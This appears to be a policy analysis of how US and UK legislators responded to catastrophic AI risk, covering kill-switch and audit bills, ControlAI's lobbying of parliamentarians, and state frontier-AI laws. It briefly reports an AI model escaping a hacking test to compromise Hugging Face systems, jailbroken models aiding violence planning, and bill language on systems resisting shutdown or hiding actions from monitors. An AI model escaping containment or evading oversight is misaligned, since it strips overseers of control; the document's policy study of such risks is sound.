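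Crane took the long-term risk seriously without anyone presenting it as a local, near-term concern. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, also looked well beyond the next election, imagining a crisis in ten years because Congress had failed to set rules. The witnesses were less alarmed; Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. However, the members were speaking at a roundtable, which produces no vote. They also had a new reason to worry, because Anthropic had recently announced a model so good at hacking that it limited access to selected customers.

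Six days later, researchers from a counter-terrorism centre at the Department of Homeland Security gave House members a closed-door demonstration comparing ordinary AI models with versions stripped of their safeguards. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that the ordinary model refused to help plan violence and the altered ones answered. Members could question the models themselves. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who had defended the clean energy credits, now chaired the Homeland Security Committee and asked about a threat to members of Congress, a danger that directly concerned the people in the room.

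Members told reporters that the session was frightening, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* describes them as having "new urgency" about regulating AI. Their quick reaction was not necessarily correct, and it is unclear from the accounts of the session whether the models offered more than a determined person could already find. The demonstration was also about misuse, so a member could leave alarmed without having heard anything about loss of control.

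The two dangers also need partly different remedies. Someone who has an altered copy of a model can keep using it after the developer shuts down its service. Testing before release is more useful in that case, because testers can find out what the model would do without its safeguards while the developer can still decide whether to publish it.

In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities. The briefings also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models. Within a few days, the same committee had heard about terrorists, vulnerable infrastructure and Chinese competition, so "urgency" could have referred to any of them. On 13 May, 35 members signed a letter about AI, which put more names on the record than the April meetings had. But as the clean energy letters of 2025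 showed, signing a letter can commit a member to very little.

The executive branch went further than Congress in June. According to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The Commerce Department used an export law to restrict the Anthropic models. Officials could act quickly because Congress had already given them this security power, even though it was poorly suited to the purpose.

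### The July incident and two House bills

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its AI had left the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI code. The incident involved two of OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company called it "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, House members introduced two bipartisan bills. The incident later made conservatives in focus groups take catastrophic risk more seriously.

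Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

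The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) explicitly covers loss of control, which it defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers incidents in which a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides actions from a monitor, or behaves in an unintended way that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The sponsors therefore wrote a security bill that still addresses the long-term danger.

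The department could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. That might still be early enough, because a system can hide something from its monitors before it hurts anyone. But if a system hides it well enough, the department would never issue an order, so the power depends on tests and monitoring that detect such behaviour.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the model had left. The model's unreleased status is a harder problem, because the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others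 and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer could lose control of a model in its own laboratory before the model earned any revenue.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. It would make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. The largest would also have to let outside organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, assess whether the plan is good enough. This outside assessment resembles the version of the testing amendment that a Republican might prefer, in which outside laboratories do the testing.

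| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Main requirement | Ability to restrict or shut down a system | Published safety plan and independent audits |
| Which companies | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to train | For yearly audits, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
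| Loss of control during a test | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Position in late November | In committee | Sponsors revising it |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers would have to consider such risks when deciding whether to use a model internally as well as whether to release it, which addresses the gap in Lieu's bill. But a model would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Read literally, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion could pass despite a 2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $200 billion.

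As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws among those the bill would displace. It also points out that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws with stronger protections for people than the federal law. The revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

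### What the order of events can show

Most of the ideas in the bills, and much of the wording, predate the incident. It looks like their cause because the bills came two days after it was disclosed.

| Proposal | Earliest dated version | Timing relative to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory federal testing of advanced models | Autumn 2025 | About nine months before |
| Independent audits | 4 June 2026 | 47 days before |
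| Shutdown powers | 13 July 2026 | 8 days before |
| Containment rules in the audit bill | 24 August 2026 | 34 days after |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 2025 testing proposal, which carried penalties of at least $1 million a day. The audit bill grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same six members who were behind that draft later introduced the FRONTIER Act, so the incident had added no sponsors by then. Every page of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July. Before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed testing by the National Security Agency, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

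The incident may have affected when members introduced the bills, and it did affect how they argued for them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it in her statement on the audit bill to argue that companies should not keep such events secret. Lieu's office said his bill addressed the problems the incident had caused.

There is better evidence that the incident influenced what came afterwards. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought new language on containing models because of it, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident ahead of a planned Senate subcommittee investigation.

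Advocates were active throughout, so their influence is hard to separate from that of events. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network spoke at the April roundtable and endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July. ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation also endorsed it. Companies lobbied too. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules on 2 June, the day after a White House order on advanced AI, and its chief executive met congressional leaders that week, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* suggests that the June draft was also a response to the audit law the Illinois legislature had just passed.

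All these pressures pushed in the same direction within a few months, and no similar Congress went without them. Comparing members who attended the April demonstration with those who did not would help only a little, because worried members were probably more likely to attend. Organisers of a future demonstration could avoid that problem by allocating seats by lottery.

The results also fell short of a law. The Associated Press reported that on 16 September the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. This bill about electricity costs got further than either bill about losing control of AI, but it was also much milder, since regulators would only have to consider the charge.

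In November, Lieu still hoped to pass his bill before the session ended. It was pending in the Homeland Security Committee, whose chair had hosted the April demonstration and whose members had spoken of urgency. His prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes chair of their caucus.

### Buying only tested systems

Congress can also influence AI through government purchasing. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains several AI provisions. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly, lists them in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026). The act creates a team to assess and oversee the AI models the defence department uses, and a task force on test environments. It sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee to consider the risks of more advanced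 systems. It also bans the department from using AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it.

The steering committee brings long-term risk into a law that nearly always passes, without any local argument. But the committee advises a department and cannot stop a private company from training a model. The ban may reduce spying and dependence on a rival, but it does nothing about loss of control at an American developer, so it is a substitute measure as a response to that risk.

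Under a purchasing rule, an agency buys only systems that have passed certain tests, so developers that want its business submit their systems for testing. This requires no general law, because a company that dislikes the condition can sell elsewhere. President Trump used this method for a different purpose in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of ideological neutrality.

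Such purchasing rules can affect companies other than the developer. If the car-parts plant also supplies the army and uses AI to inspect those parts, its contract could require a tested model, and the plant would require the same of its software supplier. Other customers also benefit if the developer sells everyone the same version. But a purchasing rule does not cover a developer with no government customers, and it need not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

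The government's influence also depends on how much it buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer sells $200 million a year to federal agencies and expects a new model to bring in $2 billion a year from everyone else. Each week of delay costs it about $38 million in sales. If the rule makes it finish the tests before releasing the model to anyone, a delay of more than about five weeks would cost it more than the federal contracts bring in, and it would do better to give them up. It could also offer the government an older model that has already passed, which would protect the agency and leave the newest model untested.

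Technology companies seem to value federal contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that they were proposing safety ideas to keep those contracts coming. The ideas were secret, so voters and most legislators could not judge them.

A customer can also ask for fewer safeguards. At the April roundtable, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to support lethal military action. A defence department that shares his concern could use its contracts to demand models that refuse fewer orders. That demand might be reasonable for a weapon under human command, but its aim differs from that of testing whether a model escapes its controls.

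Contractors' districts appear to have played little part in the argument. The sponsors' statements on the two House bills mention no local contractors or jobs, and the bodies created by the 2026 act sit inside the defence department. Burlison's question about attracting AI firms came closest to a local argument, but he was asking about business in general. Earlier defence acts offered more to particular places. Wagstaff notes that the 2024 act included AI for Navy shipyards, which a member with a shipyard could present as a particularized benefit. A testing laboratory near a military base would give local members a similar stake, but as with the vaccine plants, they might defend it whether or not it worked.

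Writing the testing amendment as a limit on purchasing has a procedural advantage. House rules generally forbid members from writing new law into a spending bill, but they allow amendments that stop agencies from spending money on a particular thing. An opponent could therefore challenge an amendment that orders every frontier developer to submit to tests. An amendment that bars agencies from buying untested frontier models would have a better chance of surviving a challenge, if it gave officials no new duties. It would protect fewer people, but the member might get a vote on it.

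State legislators have a similar opportunity. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, and President Trump's December 2025 order both exempted states' own purchases from their limits on state AI rules. A state that lost its power to regulate frontier developers could therefore still refuse to buy from those that skip testing.

### Safeguards or a faster race

Someone who learns that AI is a security matter may conclude that the country should be careful with AI, or that it should build more before China does. Many supporters of the July bills appealed to both ideas. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, three of the audit bill's six sponsors linked it to American leadership or competitiveness. Houchin said that both innovation and guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries",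 but Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and did not mention a rival.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) includes endorsements from people who supported the bill for different reasons. Beall compared shutdown systems to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and said the bill would let American AI "accelerate". Connor Leahy of ControlAI supported it as a step towards addressing the risk of human extinction. A coalition this broad helps a bill as long as its supporters think safety and speed are compatible. If a test delayed an American model by six months, a member who had accepted only Beall's argument would have good reason to oppose the bill.

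In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of a race for strategic advantage can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages the careful, open discussion that a powerful technology needs. It can also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and conflict becomes more likely. Winning might then give one country or company too much power. They proposed presenting AI instead as something that countries could develop together for shared benefit.

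Others have since challenged or refined this view. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military competition over AI is not an arms race by the usual definition but could still push countries to deploy unsafe systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a comfortable lead so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which disputes the claim that China is racing towards superintelligence and warns against basing policy on it.

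Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh could agree that a close race would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether trying to win makes the race less close or draws China into it. The answer depends largely on China's intentions, and members of Congress usually hear about those from people who already favour one answer.

A simplified calculation shows when the fear of China outweighs the case for testing. Let a safe American lead be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a safe Chinese lead some value v in between. Suppose that an untested model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that testing cuts the American figure to 4%. Suppose also that testing lowers the chance of an American lead from 70% to 55%. The expected values are

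without testing: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.90 × v = 0.63 + 0.27v

with testing: 0.55 × 0.96 + 0.45 × 0.90 × v = 0.528 + 0.405v.

Testing is better only if v is above about 0.76, so a member who regards a Chinese lead as a disaster should vote against it. But if testing takes so little time that the chance of an American lead falls only to 68%, its value becomes 0.653 + 0.288v, so testing is better for every v. Even a member who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe should then support it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that China would cut its own testing in response to an American rush. The calculation still suggests that an advocate facing a member who fears China should show how little time the tests take, instead of trying to make the member less afraid.

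The record of 2026 supports both sides. President Trump's order of December 2025 directed officials to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a policy of "global AI dominance", so the race argument was already working against state safeguards. Republicans likewise objected to the June audit draft, arguing that regulation could undermine innovation. Yet in June the same administration held back American models for security reasons, although this delayed American companies. OpenAI, which had much to lose from delay, lobbied in September for mandatory national safety rules, and for global standards even if they slowed the development of more capable models.

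The measures that became law are less encouraging. The defence act's assessment team may catch dangerous faults in the systems the department uses. But none of the act's AI provisions that Wagstaff lists would make an American developer delay a model, and the only AI companies she names as subject to a ban are Chinese. Members can support these measures whether they want safer AI or just more AI. A vote on the testing amendment would separate the two groups once the tests threatened to delay an American release.

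## Telling legislators about catastrophic risk directly

An advocate could also leave out jobs, the power grid and the race with China, and tell the House member directly that AI might kill everyone. Extinction scored lowest of the harms in the British trial of what moves the public to act. Legislators may react differently, because they hear the warning in a private meeting, can ask questions and have some power to respond. ControlAI has made the largest attempt to find out whether they do. It is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

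### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, had no contacts in Parliament when she began in September 2024. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that she had given 140 first briefings by February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

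ControlAI asked the people it briefed to back a public statement with three parts. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which boosts growth and public services, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

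When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. She kept the word, and by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the other legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the statement when they met ControlAI went on to sign it.

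The people who gave this warning work in Parliament every day, yet they misjudged what their colleagues would put their names to. An advocate who hears the same advice in Washington therefore has reason to test it before following it.

The briefings rely heavily on other people's authority. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises against announcing that AI poses an extinction risk, because a stranger from a campaign group then has to prove it. García Martínez instead hands parliamentarians the list of people who signed a 2023 warning and lets them read the names. When some reply that company heads are only advertising their products, she points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions for the same reason. Warnings from company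 heads did not persuade conservatives in the American focus groups, but those participants heard the warnings in a script and could not argue back.

The statement uses the same technique. Its first sentence accurately reports what other people have said, so an MP could sign without personally believing that AI might cause extinction. lgonza goes a little further than the text in describing the signatories as recognising AI extinction risk.

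MPs also had other reasons to sign. The statement invokes national security, one of the four usual translations, and mentions growth and public services. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, so a Labour MP could sign simply to hold ministers to that promise. García Martínez also brings press cuttings and polls to meetings to show that constituents care. In one poll, 87% of the public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. None of this gives MPs a local stake, but the briefings do more than state the risk.

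One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what they could do, since going home "very aware" would change nothing. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in the meeting. She expected large differences between the parties but did not find them, although she uses the same arguments with all of them. A parliamentarian's background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems, affected the conversation more than party did.

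### What a signature rate can show

The 48.5% signing rate has no control group. ControlAI gave everyone the same statement, so its results cannot show whether the word "extinction" gained or lost signatures. If 60 in every 100 of the same parliamentarians would have signed a similar statement about jobs and deepfakes, ControlAI lost about 12 signatures per 100 meetings by using the word. If only 30 would have signed the milder statement, it gained about 18. Even a loss of 12 might be worth accepting, because signing a statement about jobs does not commit anyone to do anything about loss of control.

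The parliamentarians were not a random sample either. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, describes cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700, so about one in twelve had received a first briefing by February 2026. García Martínez began with those already interested in AI, and the rest had at least agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject. Half of those briefed signed, but this is weak evidence of how the other eleven-twelfths would respond.

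The signing rate also rose sharply while the request stayed much the same, so something other than the word "extinction" clearly made a difference. In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers had signed. Nearly two-thirds of the second 70 would have had to sign for the overall rate to reach 48.5% after 140 briefings. That share is probably too high, because some of the first group may have signed later.

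García Martínez says support began to spread by itself after the first 40 or 50 signatures. Existing supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. More constituents were also writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website. She adds that sexualised deepfakes had made AI harms harder to ignore. If her explanation is right, the early rate of one in three is the better guide for an advocate starting in a legislature where nobody has signed yet.

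Many politicians signed without first being briefed. Lgonza counts more than 160 meetings. Even if all of them had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would produce only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. Lgonza estimates that constituents' emails directly produced between 5 and 10 signatures.

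ControlAI has fewer results to show beyond signatures. Members of the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and MPs raised the risk in speeches and committee questions. In March 2026, a dozen MPs put their names to an amendment, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement. Some of the dozen may never have signed it, so the share of signatories who backed the amendment is probably lower. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks for tangible signals, such as a signature or an introduction to a colleague. A signature is better evidence than politeness but, like the clean energy letters, it doesn't commit the signer to vote a particular way.

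### How the campaign compares with others

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They disclose an obvious conflict of interest, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They chose the comparison campaigns themselves and recommend giving ControlAI more money.

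Their figures support a more modest conclusion. Four of the eight campaigns recruited national legislators to a position in a way that allows a rough comparison:

| Campaign | Legislators | Months | Legislators per month | Per month for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (AI extinction risk) | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
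| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |

The other four are less comparable. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, mostly count people who joined a group, over 15 and 40 years respectively. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, and Greenpeace recruited voters.

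ControlAI gathered supporters quickly for its size, but the Big Ask was faster, and Zero Hour may have been as fast per member of staff. ControlAI's 16 months are counted from December 2024, but García Martínez was already asking for support that September. Counting from September lowers the rate to 6.3 supporters a month. All 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were MPs, compared with about 46 of ControlAI's, so the Pledge recruited MPs roughly two and a half times as fast.

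The comparison is unfair to ControlAI in other ways. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days, and the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that MPs sign freely, and about 200,000 people wrote letters in support of the campaign. ControlAI was warning about a danger that few MPs had heard of. The AI industry also had much better access to government. Ministers had at least 530 documented meetings with AI companies or their allies, compared with about one with ControlAI.

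However, none of this evidence isolates the effect of the message. Climate campaigners also warned of a long-term risk, and their Big Ask campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI has no comparable result yet. The Big Ask is an encouraging precedent for stating risks directly, but it had the help of a hundred organisations, and the public already accepted the danger.

### From extinction to data centres

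On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed new clause 12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the clause, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalist party) co-sponsored it. It would have let the government give a minister "last-resort" powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency.

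The full text appears in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). An emergency had to meet three conditions: an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result threatened a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI that could escape human oversight.

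The clause mentions "superintelligent AI" but not "extinction". The campaign had told legislators about catastrophic risk directly, but it produced a proposal about data centres and cyber emergencies, partly because an amendment has to fit the subject of its bill. The wording also limited the powers. A minister could have used them only after an AI system had helped to compromise a network. The system also had to be available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so the powers did not cover a model that a developer kept in its own laboratory. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress has a similar gap.

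MPs debated the bill on 16 June but never voted on Sobel's clause. They rejected the three amendments they did vote on, then passed the bill without a formal vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill went to the House of Lords, where peers revived the idea. By early September they were asking for emergency shutdown powers to protect national security, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

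Sobel had meanwhile made a much more direct proposal, introducing a bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Their letter called superintelligence a "national and international security threat", so even this direct request for a ban framed the risk as a security issue.

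The government told reporters that the ban was not the right approach, and Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, reported that it also opposed the last-resort power. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the Cabinet Office argued that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a serious objection to a national off switch, since most frontier developers are American, but a weaker one to the letter's other request, for an international agreement, which would address the same problem. Sobel's bill was due for a second reading on 13 November. He had introduced it under a procedure that gives backbenchers a short speech but no guaranteed time afterwards, and such bills rarely become law.

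On 19 October, the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets what appears to be the same proposal more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the proposal is closer to the House member's testing amendment than anything ControlAI's supporters had persuaded the government to accept.

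The campaign may have made ministers keener to offer something, but they had other reasons too, including the Hugging Face incident in July and the growing number of cyberattacks on British companies. The government accepted a measure it could justify on cyber security grounds within weeks of rejecting two that went further. A supporter of translation would call that a success for the security frame. ControlAI could reply that ministers might have offered nothing without a hundred parliamentarians talking about superintelligence, and the order of events doesn't show which side is right.

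### Briefings in Congress

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Most staffers had no firm opinion on AI and were glad to meet someone who would answer basic questions, though he had expected them to treat human extinction as science fiction. He describes the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue he wrote with hath under the name Orpheus.

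Many staffers seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to do anything about it. They were glad somebody else was working on the problem and did not expect their member of Congress to join in. About one office in ten was considering introducing legislation or taking a major part in someone else's. Wasil left with roughly four contacts, about 6% to 8% of the people he met, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill.

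That figure is much lower than ControlAI's 48.5%, but Wasil counted strong allies, while ControlAI counted signatures. He mostly met junior and mid-level staff, who cannot take a public position for their member, and he had no statement for anyone to sign. Like the British parliamentarian who asked what to do next, many of them wanted something to act on. They asked whether he had a draft bill, and he later wished he had brought one.

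Wasil was also less direct in his meetings than it might appear. He described global security risks and discussed extinction when staffers asked, but he listed loss of control among other dangers and rarely made it his main point. He wrote afterwards that he would probably emphasise it more. One prominent person in AI governance had told him not to go at all, and he thought the professional culture in Washington discouraged people from saying plainly what they believed. He also accepted that some established advocates might lose influence if they were completely direct, though a newcomer has less influence to lose.

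ControlAI began its own briefings in Congress in mid-2025. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress in about nine months, along with staff from more than 90 offices. That is about 1.7 members a month per full-time employee, compared with roughly 2.5 parliamentarians in the UK. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in nine months, or 11 a month. ControlAI has therefore met members more slowly in Washington, where offices have more staff to take meetings on a member's behalf.

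It is unclear whether American members are harder to persuade. ControlAI's page on its US work lists more than 100 briefings of members and staff and 195,000 messages from constituents, but no number of supporters to compare with the British figure. The messages suggest that warnings of extinction can mobilise some people, but ControlAI's website makes writing easy, and one person can send several messages. The organisation refuses to support moratoriums on data centres, probably the most popular local cause in AI politics, because they do not deal with extinction risk and it does not want to win a substitute for measures that do.

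### Three state laws

State legislators have enacted the strongest American laws that name catastrophic risk. California's is State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, after the legislature passed it in 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and let the state sue those whose models caused severe harm. Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

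The new law was just as explicit about the danger, and its findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It defines catastrophic risk by the same thresholds the FRONTIER Act later used, including more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But it requires less of companies. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

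Both bills had the same sponsor, went to the same governor and addressed the same danger, but the second required less of developers. This suggests that Newsom objected in 2024 more to the bill's requirements than to talk of catastrophe. But other things had also changed by the second year. Newsom had commissioned a report from academic experts, which recommended more transparency, and Congress had tried and failed to block state AI laws.

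Local stakes did enter the argument in California, mainly as a reason for restraint in regulating. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his office stressed that the state could protect communities while its AI industry kept growing, and noted that California had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and the leading share of AI job advertisements. A careless law might endanger these jobs, so the governor had to show that SB 53 would not. The law also provided for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Legislators who supported the law could present the cluster to constituents as a benefit to the state, but it would not make any frontier model safer.

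New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating lower fines and bringing the bill closer to California's law. She argued publicly that the leading technology states needed a common standard because the federal government had failed to set one. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, presented it as a victory for public safety over the profits of powerful technology companies. Neither argument depends on a particular plant, data centre or district, though the second appeals to a present-day concern, voters' resentment of technology companies.

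Coordination between legislators also shaped the New York law. Bores had started a private group chat for Democratic state legislators working on frontier AI, with nine members from seven states, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. He told Axios that lobbyists were going from state to state, sometimes telling different people different things. Bores and his co-sponsor dropped a section on outside audits that they thought negotiations had weakened. Members from other states had worried that a weak rule in New York would become the most anyone could pass elsewhere. Sponsors like these already cared about catastrophic risk and did not need a local reason to act, though they still needed enough votes from other legislators.

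Illinois then adopted a stronger rule, SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits bring no grant or factory to an Illinois town. But the law's text is poor evidence of why members voted for it, since they could have feared a catastrophe, disliked technology companies or followed their party leaders.

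Public statements by governors and sponsors have a similar weakness, because politicians write them to please as many people as possible after the bargaining is over. The statements in California and New York show that supporters could defend these laws without promising local benefits, but not which argument changed a doubtful member's vote. All three laws passed in states that Democrats control, so they are a poor guide to how a Republican legislature would respond.

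They give only limited support for talking about extinction. A disaster that kills 60 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, and a legislator can want to prevent one without having any opinion on whether AI could end humanity. This threshold lets advocates talk openly about loss of control while asking legislators to believe much less than ControlAI asks them to.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

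The most direct American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, the same month as Sobel's bill. The act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The magazine's main objection is that the list of precursors is broad enough to cover systems people already use.

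The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That version would still address loss of control but let developers keep selling most of what they sell now. Sanders, by contrast, called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

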